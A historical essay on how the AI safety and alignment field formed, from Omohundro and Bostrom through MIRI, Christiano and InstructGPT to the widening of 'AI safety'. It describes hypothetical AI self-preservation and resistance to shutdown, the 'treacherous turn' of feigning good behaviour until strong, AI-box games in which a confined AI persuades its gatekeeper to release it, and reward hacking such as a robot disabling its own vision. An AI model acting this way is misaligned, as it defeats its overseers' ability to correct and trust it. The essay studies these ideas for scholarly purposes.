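Omohundro's argument does not require the machine to feel fear or value its own life. It supplies the motive missing from Vinge's argument about confinement. *Friendly artificial intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry from 2013, paraphrases Omohundro's drives as tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted", so he was describing a default that designers might be able to change.

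The argument depends mostly on its first step. Chess programs far stronger than any human do not resist being switched off, because they represent only the board. The argument applies to a machine that models the wider world, including itself, and consistently pursues one goal there. Burden points out that people, the most generally intelligent creatures we know, do not obviously behave this way. High intelligence may therefore not require such consistency, although designers could still build it into a machine.

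Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave the field a name closer to its present one. He presented *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach* at a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011, and the proceedings came out in 2013. He thought other researchers were misguided in trying to teach machines to make moral decisions. He proposed "a new science of safety engineering for intelligent artificial agents" and challenged researchers to build systems that could prove themselves safe even while improving themselves. Weld and Etzioni had already written about safe agents in 1994, but Yampolskiy gave work on superhuman machines the name of an engineering discipline. Unlike Leveson's engineers, who had accidents to study, he was asking for proofs about a machine nobody had built. He also argued that research on general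 AI was itself unethical, and few later users of the name have agreed.

### Bostrom's synthesis

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, combined these ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014). His argument depends on two claims about goals and one about speed.

The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, so a machine could be brilliant and still have making paperclips as its only goal. This is an argument against expecting a sufficiently clever machine to become good by itself. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it leaves open which goals a particular method of building AI tends to produce.

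Instrumental convergence, Bostrom's more general version of Omohundro's drives, is the idea that machines with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Burden retells Bostrom's example of a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop. The limit fails as a safeguard because the machine can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly. It therefore has a reason to keep checking, and to convert the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

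For speed, Bostrom offered a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power (O) is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance (R) is how hard the system is to improve. Intelligence (I) grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R. O grows slowly while people do the design work, but rises with I once the machine does most of it. If O is proportional to I and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R also rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows only linearly. Under this formula, Good's explosion depends on R, which nobody knew how to measure. Bostrom judged a fast or moderately fast rise more likely than one lasting decades.

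A fast rise matters because it could be over before a rival project begins its own. The leading project might then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological and other advantages to dominate the world completely. If its AI had the wrong goals, nobody would be strong enough to correct them.

Bostrom called the task of preventing this the control problem and sorted the proposed solutions into two groups. Capability control limits what the machine can do, for instance by confining it or installing alarms that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes its goals, through rules or something like CEV. He distrusted capability control as a long-term solution. Yudkowsky had tested confinement informally by playing a confined AI in text conversations with a human gatekeeper, who was supposed to keep him in. Timelines Wiki lists three games between 2002 and 2005, and the gatekeeper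 released him every time. He lost two later games and kept the conversations secret, so the games show little more than that some people can be persuaded to release the AI.

Bostrom also argued that a weak machine with bad goals has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. He called this change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of good goals, even though engineers usually rely on tests to gain confidence in a product. The theory is also hard to refute, because it is consistent with both good and bad behaviour.

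### One machine, one leap

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm describe the common expectation that sometime in the next century a self-improving AI could become so powerful that people could not stop it from achieving its goals. If those goals differ from ours, the result could be disastrous. In the texts of these years, the machine is usually a single, deliberately designed agent with a goal that could in principle be written down. It becomes powerful suddenly, and its makers are a small group who may or may not understand the danger.

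The predicted date had meanwhile become vaguer. Yudkowsky had given 2010 in his plan. By April 2004 the institute wrote of "the next few years or decades" in its description of itself, which *The Singularity Institute* (Nova, 2004) reproduces, and the CEV essay of that spring referred to an "unknown deadline". When 2010 passed without a seed AI, it did little to discredit the forecast, which no longer included that date. The lack of a date also supported the argument for starting work at once, since nobody could say how much time was left.

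At the end of 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued against the idea of a sudden leap in a long exchange with Yudkowsky on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange, and "foom" was their slang for the leap. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented effects and that some people should be working on making it friendly. But he thought there was less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded system would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 percent.

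Hanson made the case with an imaginary company, UberTool. Tools help people make better tools, and sometimes a group of tools improve one another unusually fast. UberTool tells investors that it has found such a group and will keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly take over most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He argued that bursts of mutual improvement are common and usually run out. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

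The transitions to farming and industry had spread through trade, copying and migration, so the first farmers and the first factory owners did not end up with everything. Hanson expected another great acceleration, perhaps to an economy that doubled in weeks, and thought many people and firms would share in it. He thought it more likely to come from computer copies of human brains than from hand-written AI. He also doubted that a few deep insights into the design of minds would be enough, because he thought most ability comes from a large stock of detailed knowledge, which a small team cannot accumulate faster than the rest of the world combined.

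Yudkowsky replied that economic history covers only growth driven by human brains, whose basic design stayed the same. A company with better tools still employs the same kind of people, but an AI that rewrites itself gets better at making further improvements. He pointed to human evolution, where fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that chimpanzees could not compete with.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about which past events count as comparable, and no experiment in 2008 could settle that. They debated it again in person in 2011. Later events have supported some of Hanson's views more than others. Language models drew their ability from a vast amount of human knowledge, and several companies built comparable models, much as he would have expected. But the brain copies he favoured did not arrive first. This record is also weak evidence about what happens once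 AI does most of the work of improving AI, because people improved these systems.

### Machines that learned from human writing

In 2001, Yudkowsky recommended that companies build commercial AI systems they could make Friendlier later, and observed that no firm would want its data-mining program "arguing with the CEO" about layoffs. He considered commercial systems of the time very unlikely to threaten humanity. He expected the decisive machine to come from a project deliberately trying to build one. He doubted that "pouring massive amounts of experience into some framework" would automatically yield general intelligence, and thought the field had already seen too much of that.

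Language models came fairly close to that recipe and turned out to be, in Burden's words, "surprisingly general". The earlier texts had mainly presented trained systems as examples of other people's mistakes, such as the AI that learns to please by making people smile.

Yudkowsky had expected programmers to educate an AI over a long period by answering its questions one at a time. A model trained on human writing picks up much of what people mean by harm, fairness or a reasonable request, so much of his acquisition problem turned out to be easier than he supposed. Learning from text did not solve the problem he called structure, because a system can predict exactly what people would approve of without being disposed to do it.

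Customers also had almost no role in the earlier texts. The AI answered to its programmers or to humanity as a whole, and it went from its first success to its final power without a period in which millions of strangers used it, complained about it and found ways to misuse it. Companies that sell language models have had such a period, and have corrected many faults after release. They could do so because they were still able to change their systems, and Yudkowsky expected that the makers of the first superhuman machine would lose that ability.

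## How "alignment" was named and how its meaning split

"Friendly AI" was an awkward name for a research field because people took "friendly" in its ordinary sense and pictured a pleasant machine. Bostrom's "control problem" suggested a struggle with a machine that had already gone wrong. Late in 2014, some of the researchers who had used these names began to write about "alignment" instead. The new name spread to people who disagreed about what kind of machines to expect and how soon, and they came to use it in different senses depending on those expectations.

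### Older uses of the word

The word "alignment" was in use before AI researchers adopted it. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, a 2025 post on the blog Language Log, quotes the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt, who wrote in 1976 about "aligning actions", the apologies, excuses and disclaimers people use to rescue an awkward situation. Such remarks let people fit their conduct to one another and carry on. They also reconcile what somebody has done with what the surrounding culture expects, and the blogger thinks this is exactly what AI researchers now mean by alignment.

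Stokes and Hewitt's "aligning actions" only partly resemble AI alignment. People perform them when something has gone wrong, mostly by talking, and a good apology can restore harmony without undoing the deed. A chatbot that apologizes after wrongly deleting a file is performing an aligning action in this sense, but it may still be badly aligned by the standards of AI developers, who hope for conduct that needs no apology.

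The fantasy game *Dungeons & Dragons* also uses the word. A reader commenting on the post traces this use to *Chainmail*, an earlier game of large battles between Law and Chaos, in which a creature's alignment showed which side it would fight on. The AI researchers may have had one of these uses in mind, but their early texts show no sign of it.

### Who named the problem

The phrase "value alignment" had been used in print for artificial agents by 2002. *User-Agent Value Alignment* (Shapiro and Shachter, 2002) starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party, such as an employer, delegates work to another whose aims differ from its own. In the paper, the principal is a user and the agent is a machine with a limited range of senses and actions. The two also have no shared way of framing the task, so the user may care about things the machine cannot detect. The paper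 identifies conditions for trust between them and proves that it is always possible to create those conditions.

Shapiro and Shachter wrote the paper for a symposium of AAAI, a scholarly society for AI research. The contents page of AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* also lists a paper on an adaptive system for cars and one on primates called "What Monkeys See and Don't Do". Few people cited Shapiro and Shachter's paper afterwards.

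On 14 November 2014, the online magazine *Edge* published Lanier (2014), *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared the fear of an AI takeover to old religious ideas about the end of days. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, was invited to reply, and thought Lanier and others were answering the weakest arguments. The danger, Russell wrote, was a machine that makes excellent decisions in pursuit of an objective that "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) later quoted this sentence in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Russell also used the phrase "value alignment problem", and did not mention Shapiro and Shachter.

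Participants tell the story differently. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), recalls that in 2014 Russell and MIRI were both looking for a term to replace "Friendly AI" and both disliked "the control problem". Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both began to use it in public.

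The dates of MIRI's drafts fit this account. Its research agenda reportedly still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. But the dates fit a simpler explanation just as well, that somebody at MIRI read Russell's essay and took the word from it. Earlier drafts had described a system "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", so MIRI was using the adjective before it adopted the name "aligned AI".

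Bensinger's colleague Nate Soares skimmed one version of this history and said it did not quite match his memory. When an event host asked Russell, he reportedly answered that he had not coined the name. That report is second-hand, and it is unclear which name he meant. It does not necessarily contradict Bensinger, because Russell could have proposed a word he had picked up elsewhere.

Russell used "alignment" before MIRI did, so the documents rule out the popular account that credits Yudkowsky or his circle with the word. Language Log agrees with a reader who gave that account, but its evidence is a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2016, when the word had been in public use for more than a year. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (23 December 2014) announced the first MIRI text to define it. MIRI did more than Russell to make "alignment" the name of a field, and Russell later moved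 back toward "control", which appears in the subtitle of his 2019 book. No known document shows who first said the word in conversation.

In Bensinger's account, Russell and MIRI discovered only gradually that they meant different things by "value alignment". Russell meant building a machine with good goals that defers to people, while MIRI meant getting good results from powerful AI by whatever technical means worked, including confining the machine and limiting what it could do. MIRI dropped "value" from the name because it did not want people to think that teaching a machine values was the whole problem.

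Russell explained his version most clearly in a second piece for Edge. He described a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and infers that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. The robot learns what its owner wants and helps provide it, without coming to want coffee itself. The technique, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from behaviour to the goals that would explain it. Russell admitted that people's behaviour is a poor guide because they are inconsistent and weak-willed, but he saw solid commercial reasons to solve the problem, since nobody would want a robot that misjudged what people want.

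### From human interests to the operators' interests

MIRI's agenda of December 2014, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), defined a smarter-than-human system as "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". This required the system to pursue the goals it was given, the goals to be good, and the system to help its programmers correct it, because the first version would certainly contain mistakes.

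Most of the agenda is pure theory about how an ideal machine would reason, and Soares and Fallenstein justified this with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, since no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and countermoves. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who knows about this ideal understands what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence before anyone built a machine that had it.

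This programme suited people who did not know what kind of AI was coming or when. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that the work would help whether smarter-than-human systems arrived "in ten years or in one hundred years". Weld and Etzioni had expected society to reject unsafe agents, and Soares and Fallenstein asked what would happen if it failed to.

The paper's title refers to human interests, but its pages on how a machine could learn values refer mostly to the preferences of the machine's "operators". A footnote adds "Or of all humans, or of all sapient creatures, etc." According to the paper, operators with total control of a superintelligence would hold unprecedented power, which would be a moral hazard of extraordinary proportions. It then leaves the philosophy aside.

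Eighteen months later, the definition itself included the operators. In May 2016, MIRI announced in *A new MIRI research program with a machine learning focus* that half its research team, three people, would spend most of the next year on a new agenda. It cited recent impressive progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. These simple methods seemed very powerful and general, and MIRI wanted to know what would happen if similar techniques led to AGI.

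The new agenda followed on 27 July (MIRI, *New paper*, 2016). In it, Taylor and colleagues asked how to make sure that the behaviour of learning systems "is aligned with the interests of the operators". In their example, researchers ask a system to plan the search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. They would be happy with a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not with one to fill the world with robotic laboratories that get quick results and ruin the biosphere. An aligned system would choose the first kind of plan without anyone having to list every disaster it should avoid.

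MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), written up from a talk by the agenda's first author, Jessica Taylor, explains that the agenda assumed future AI would probably rely on something like deep learning and that AGI might arrive within a couple of decades. Taylor was not confident of either. She proposed aiming for AI that carries out a limited task, such as building a million houses, rather than AI that works out what is good for humanity and does it. She hoped that limited systems would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe, after which people could attempt the more ambitious kind under less time pressure. *MIRI update and fundraising case*, an online discussion of the institute's plans, describes the agenda as a response to a fairly pessimistic scenario in which little time is left and AI systems are hardly more principled than the deep learning of the day.

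Even a small task can go wrong in the way Omohundro had described. Taylor imagined a machine that must put a sandwich in a room. If it just makes one, it might have a 99.9 percent chance of success, because somebody could switch it off first. Preventing people from interfering could raise the chance to 99.9999 percent. One line of research in the agenda, mild optimisation, therefore looked for ways to build a machine that stops at 99.9 percent.

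Another line concerned machines that know when to ask. A classifier that has seen only house cats and dogs cannot tell from its training whether a lion counts as a cat. Taylor described an existing method, "Knows What It Knows" learning, as a game. For each input *x* there is a true answer *y* between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a person would label the picture "cat". The learner may give an estimate *ŷ*, or it may decline to answer, in which case it sees a label from a person. It loses the game if it ever gives an estimate with

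|*ŷ* − *y*| > *ε*,

where *ε* is the largest error anyone will accept. To play well, it keeps every model that has fitted the answers so far, and asks for help whenever these models disagree by more than *ε*. With high probability it can win without asking too often, provided that the true model is one of a small set or belongs to a simple linear family. A real environment is far too complicated to meet this condition, as Taylor acknowledged.

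In this work "aligned" has come to mean something like "a machine its operators can direct and correct". Bensinger later explained the change in the same terms. He said deep learning had convinced MIRI that coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's scheme for acting on humanity's improved wishes, was no longer realistic for the first powerful AI. Progress was too fast for anybody to settle the details, and the successful systems were proving much harder to analyse and aim than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001. Bensinger gave this explanation in retrospect, but the announcement of May 2016 and Taylor's talk both support it.

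Outsiders noticed that "alignment" had become ambiguous. *The value alignment problems problem* (2017), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, reports that AI researchers typically answered "the user's values" when pressed about whose values they meant, while Russell spoke of the human race. The post objects that these user's values are only preferences. A machine that helped a burglar open a lock would satisfy the burglar's preference, but it would be aligned with hardly anyone else's interests.

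### Trying to do what someone wants

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had been calling his subject "AI control". He switched to "alignment" in 2017 after Bensinger suggested it in an email discussion, though he later thought he had misunderstood what Bensinger meant. In April 2018 he published a definition in which an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do."

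Under this definition, A can make mistakes and still be aligned, because alignment depends only on what A is "trying" to do. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is mistaken but still aligned. Better knowledge would make A more useful but no more aligned. The definition also leaves out the question of what H ought to want, as well as ways of coping with an AI that is trying to do something else, such as confining it. To distinguish this property from broader definitions of alignment, people now call it intent alignment, the name Christiano used in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

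Christiano told the interviewer that he imagined AI systems doing "all the things humans currently do for each other". In this future, many assistants would each take instructions from somebody, whereas Yudkowsky had expected a single machine to take charge of everything. Christiano considered it urgent to get powerful machines to try to help, and much less urgent to work out what people should want. Supporters of his definition added that a machine that was trying to help could also help people work out what they should want. Christiano later regretted having put his ranking of the two problems next to the definition, because he did not think anyone should settle research priorities by choosing what a word means.

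Critics still had a reasonable objection to the narrow meaning. A machine that tries to help people could give them so much power so quickly that their moral judgement fails to keep up, or could persuade them of an attractive but false moral theory. It would be aligned by Christiano's definition even while doing this, so anyone who hears that alignment is *the* problem may conclude that such dangers are minor.

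Some at MIRI preferred a broader definition, which covered everything involved in making advanced AI produce good outcomes. Christiano replied that this would include most AI research, since a machine that predicts the world better will often produce better outcomes too. He was right that a field can't be defined so broadly that nearly every AI researcher already belongs to it. But solving the narrow problem would mean only that machines are trying to do what their operators want, and the operators may want terrible things.

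By the time Bensinger looked back on these arguments, he counted three projects that still shared the name:

- Intent alignment, in which an AI tries to do what its user wants.
- What he called the "strawberry problem": getting an AI to do a few very hard and specific things safely. The standard example is to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without causing anything strange or disruptive on the way.
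- Alignment in the spirit of coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI works out how to make the whole future good.

The strawberries stand in for a "pivotal act", a task that would end the period of danger, for instance by stopping anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The plan makes sense only if a careful group is the first to build an AI capable of such an act and has perhaps six months before the next group catches up. A critic objected that an AI built to end a risk period by reliably doing a few specific things is a superintelligent weapon that one group uses to impose its will on everybody. Bensinger answered that the acts he had in mind did not involve attacking anyone, but by then he had given up on the plan. He thought alignment was too difficult to rely on and wanted international agreements to stop AI development.

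Academic writers have not agreed on a meaning either. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment and found that researchers share a rough idea of it, but that their definitions, when they give any, are diverse and often shallow. In *Value Alignment*, a lecture for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, Hu (2026) defines the problem as designing agents that do what we really want, which could mean what we intend, what we prefer or what would be good for us. Hu then points out that this list leaves out people other than the user.

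### GPT-3 and the turn to products

Until about 2020, many AI researchers thought it silly to talk about what a machine was trying to do. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released that year, changed their minds, according to the AI safety researcher David Krueger (2026) in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. He recalls that the model could do most of what ChatGPT later did, but only for people who knew how to prompt it. It predicted the next word of text from the internet and did not follow instructions. To get the French for "apple", a user could type a short list of fruits with their French names, end it with "Apple" and an arrow, and expect the model to continue the pattern with "Pomme". A plain request might produce a translation or more requests of the same kind, since a list of questions is also likely text.

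OpenAI fixed this with training on human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the work in 2022 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, and named the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on some 13,000 of these examples so that it would imitate them.
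2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score.
3. The main model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an automatic procedure adjusted the main model's weights to raise the scores.

The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If it gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

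1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted odds are even, and a larger gap makes the prediction more confident. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions match the contractors' choices as closely as possible. In the third stage, the team also penalised the main model for moving too far from the version that had imitated people, because a model trained for long enough to raise its score tends to produce badly written answers that still score well.

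Contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85 percent of the time. InstructGPT's last stage of training used less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. A company could therefore improve its model greatly with little extra computing, and the same basic method went into ChatGPT at the end of that year.

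The paper called this alignment and said the model was aligned to OpenAI's contractors, the instructions OpenAI gave them, and the customers whose prompts were used. The authors did not claim to have captured human values in general. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73 percent of comparisons. InstructGPT was also more obedient in unwelcome ways. When users asked for abusive text, it produced worse abuse than GPT-3 had, which is roughly what one would expect from intent alignment.

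### Four years to align a superintelligence

InstructGPT depended on people who could tell a good answer from a bad one. If a machine becomes much more capable than its judges, they may reward answers that only look good. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to solve this problem and named it "Superalignment". Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike, who had worked on InstructGPT, led it. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

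The Superalignment team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, and then to run it on a huge scale. Soares and Fallenstein had considered something similar in MIRI's first agenda. They expected early smarter-than-human systems to do much of the later work, but warned against relying on a machine to research whether machines accept correction if it has a reason to deceive the people correcting it. The Superalignment team hoped to manage this risk by first using weaker systems that people could still check.

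Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The four-year deadline OpenAI had promised to meet runs out in July 2027. That promise bound the company only as long as the people who cared most about it stayed, whereas in Van Lente's account promises turn into requirements.

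### Does the word make things sound safer than they are?

Krueger argues that researchers took up "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what we want, while the older problem was to get them to *want* to do what we want. A model can succeed at a task without having the motives anybody hoped for, and it may fail only because it lacks the skill. Companies that call a model aligned usually mean that it seems aligned to the people who built it. Soares and Fallenstein had rejected that standard in 2014, writing that it was not enough for a system to seem to meet their three challenges, and that people also need a theory of why their confidence is justified. Krueger calls the missing part "assurance", the ability to tell whether training has worked, and suspects that it may be much harder than the training itself. He compares training a model to giving a dog treats for doing tricks,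 which leaves the owner to guess what the dog has learned.

The word "alignment" also sounds absolute. No model has ever been perfectly aligned, and nobody knows how much alignment is enough. That depends on what the system is for. A translation app that does what its user intends is good enough. An agent that acts on its own guesses about what people would like needs a far better grasp of their values, especially if they cannot take back the power they have given it. A machine might also be aligned with a company that cares only about profit. Krueger complains that each of these confusions makes the situation look better than it is.

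That is true of most company announcements, though the word can also exaggerate. People have called an image generator misaligned for drawing a hand with the wrong number of fingers, which makes a harmless lack of skill sound like a fault in its goals.

Ouyang and colleagues had already given the best defence of the practical sense in 2022. They chose to improve existing systems rather than think abstractly about hypothetical ones, because they could quickly learn what works. They conceded that they would not encounter the problems that arise only with superhuman machines, but they could measure a working system, which the theorists of 2014 had no way to do.

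But such measurements support only limited claims. InstructGPT's results show what one group of contractors preferred on one set of prompts. "This model is aligned" is a much broader claim, and Krueger doubts that any developer could justify it.

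## How "AI safety" widened and who objected

While "alignment" was acquiring several meanings, "AI safety" came to cover more subjects. At the start of 2015 the term mostly referred to work on superhuman machines. By the middle of 2016 it also covered cleaning robots and speech recognisers, and in the 2020s people argued over whether it should include racial bias, loneliness and the treatment of the workers who label data.

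### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to work on extreme risks from technology, invited AI builders, economists, lawyers and philosophers to a conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI's page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme. On Sunday afternoon Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Vinge and Yudkowsky on the panel. Monday morning's sessions covered law and ethics. The organisers remarked that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 deaths a year on American roads, the makers would face 16,000 lawsuits and get no thanks.

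FLI called the meeting an AI safety conference, but *Wired* called it an "AI ethics conference" in *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge helped pay for it. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from 11 January, lists "AI scientists" and "AI safety researchers" as separate groups. The safety researchers it names are Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, so CSER was using the term for people who wrote about superintelligence.

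The notice announced the open letter that came out of the meeting, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The body of the letter calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", explains that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and does not use the word "safety". Hardly anybody could object to that goal. Yudkowsky and Soares signed, but so did Weld and Etzioni, as well as the heads of the leading industrial laboratories. More than 11,000 people eventually signed. Within days Musk gave FLI 10 million dollars for research. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, he said he had signed because "AI safety is important".

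Attached to the letter was a longer document with the same title, which did the most to connect the two subjects. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) divided the research into "short-term" and "long-term" priorities and used the same four headings for both: verification, validity, security and control. Its short-term example for validity was a robot vacuum cleaner that must pick up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container to pick up the same dirt again. The long-term example was a very capable system that takes over the signal that rewards it. Short-term control concerned how a self-driving car hands control back to a person, and long-term control concerned a machine that avoids being switched off because that would prevent it from finishing its task.

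A reader who cared only about cars could therefore see the second half as a natural continuation of the first. Such readers did not have to believe that superintelligence was likely. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quoted an earlier panel of AI researchers who had expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, and argued that the chance only had to be non-negligible, just as a small chance of fire justifies a modest payment for home insurance.

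### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues proposed a list of experiments on the wider subject. They worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and one of them, Paul Christiano, had a grant from FLI. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design a real AI system badly. They noted that people often called the work of reducing such accidents "AI safety" in public discussions.

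They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because the quickest route goes through it.
- **Reward hacking.** It earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask people about every object it finds.
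- **Safe exploration.** While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking happen because the designer wrote down the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem even when the designer could recognise the right behaviour, because checking it frequently takes too much time or money. In the other two problems, the objective is correct, but the robot learns from too little experience or the wrong kind.

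Weld and Etzioni's "safe" agent of 1994 protected only what somebody had put on a list. Amodei and colleagues asked how a robot could protect things such as a vase without a list. The simplest idea is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. If *s*₀ is the state of the office at the start and *sᵢ* is its state now, the robot loses points in proportion to the distance between them, *d*(*sᵢ*, *s*₀). But this robot would also resist changes that other people make, since those increase the distance too. A better version compares the future that the robot's plan would produce with the future in which it does nothing. This separates the robot's effects from everybody else's, but doing nothing can itself be unsafe, for example if the robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. Somebody also still has to define distance, and the definition determines whether a spinning fan counts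 as a constant feature of the room or as continual change.

Another approach is to limit the robot's influence over its surroundings, using a measure from information theory that counts how many different outcomes its actions can select between. But a button that cuts power to a million homes scores only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

None of this requires a superhuman machine. Amodei and colleagues wrote that discussing extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They still expected their work to help with risks "both short- and long-term", and cited Bostrom and MIRI. They said they strongly supported research on privacy, fairness and security but treated these as other classes of problem, so the paper that did most to widen "AI safety" left discrimination outside it.

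### The motive for widening

In 2026, Krueger said that people who feared human extinction took up the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make their concern legitimate by adding things like "making self-driving cars not crash". He knew some of the people involved, and Amodei and colleagues thank him for detailed feedback on their paper, but he is describing other people's motives eleven years later. His example also fits the FLI document, which discusses cars at some length, better than it fits the Amodei paper, which uses a cleaning robot as its example.

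Dan Hendrycks, who wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) with three colleagues, later explained that the paper was for an academic audience, much of which "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". He then covered many of the same research areas again for readers who were open to that discussion.

This evidence makes it likely that respectability was one motive, but it does not show that the wider meaning was a pretence. FLI put the intelligence explosion on its programme. Amodei and colleagues' stated reason for avoiding the subject was that experiments on existing systems produce results that people can check, and readers can judge that reason without knowing what the researchers privately hoped. A designer who cannot stop a robot from hiding the mess is unlikely to know how to stop a much cleverer machine from doing something similar.

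A drawback of the compromise was that researchers could now use "AI safety" for different fields, even when citing the same paper. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) cites Amodei and colleagues for the view that AI safety deals with behaviour that departs from the designer's intentions. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) also calls their paper a landmark, but says that the field "focuses on long-term risks associated with the creation of AGI". A programmer fixing a robot vacuum cleaner works in AI safety under the first definition, but probably not under the second.

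### Near-term, long-term and existential

For some years, people tried to avoid disputes over the word "safety" by adding adjectives to it. "Short-term" or "near-term" safety covered self-driving cars, robots and often all of AI ethics, the research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. "Long-term" safety covered superintelligence.

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" came to indicate how bad a harm is and which researchers study it, as well as when it is expected. This usage makes sense only if people assume that catastrophe is far away, since a fatal car crash in 2050 would count as a "near-term" harm and a catastrophe in 2027 as a "long-term" one. Krueger says this assumption never seemed right to him and looks worse now that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years. He also complains that the labels grouped AI ethics with preventing car crashes, although different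 people work on them.

Shorter forecasts are probably the main reason the labels lost favour, though the evidence for this is mostly testimony like Krueger's. The labels were still in use in 2024, when a study by Ahmed and colleagues described people who work on AI safety as wanting to prevent "catastrophic long-term events".

Some researchers distinguished AI risks by the size of the harm instead of by date. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) examined how 29 areas of technical research might affect humanity's survival. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) reports their view that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk, but that solving those systems' safety problems might help with existential safety later, as might work on present problems that are not about safety. The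 last point matters in the dispute with AI ethics because it gives people who worry about extinction their own reason to care about research on, for example, who is accountable for an automated decision.

The Future of Life Institute also adopted the longer name, "AI existential safety". Its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) includes research on the most likely ways for AI to cause an existential catastrophe and on what could make one less likely. It also includes work arguing that the field has chosen the wrong problems. In 2015, the institute had called a meeting about jobs, lawsuits and superintelligence an "AI safety conference".

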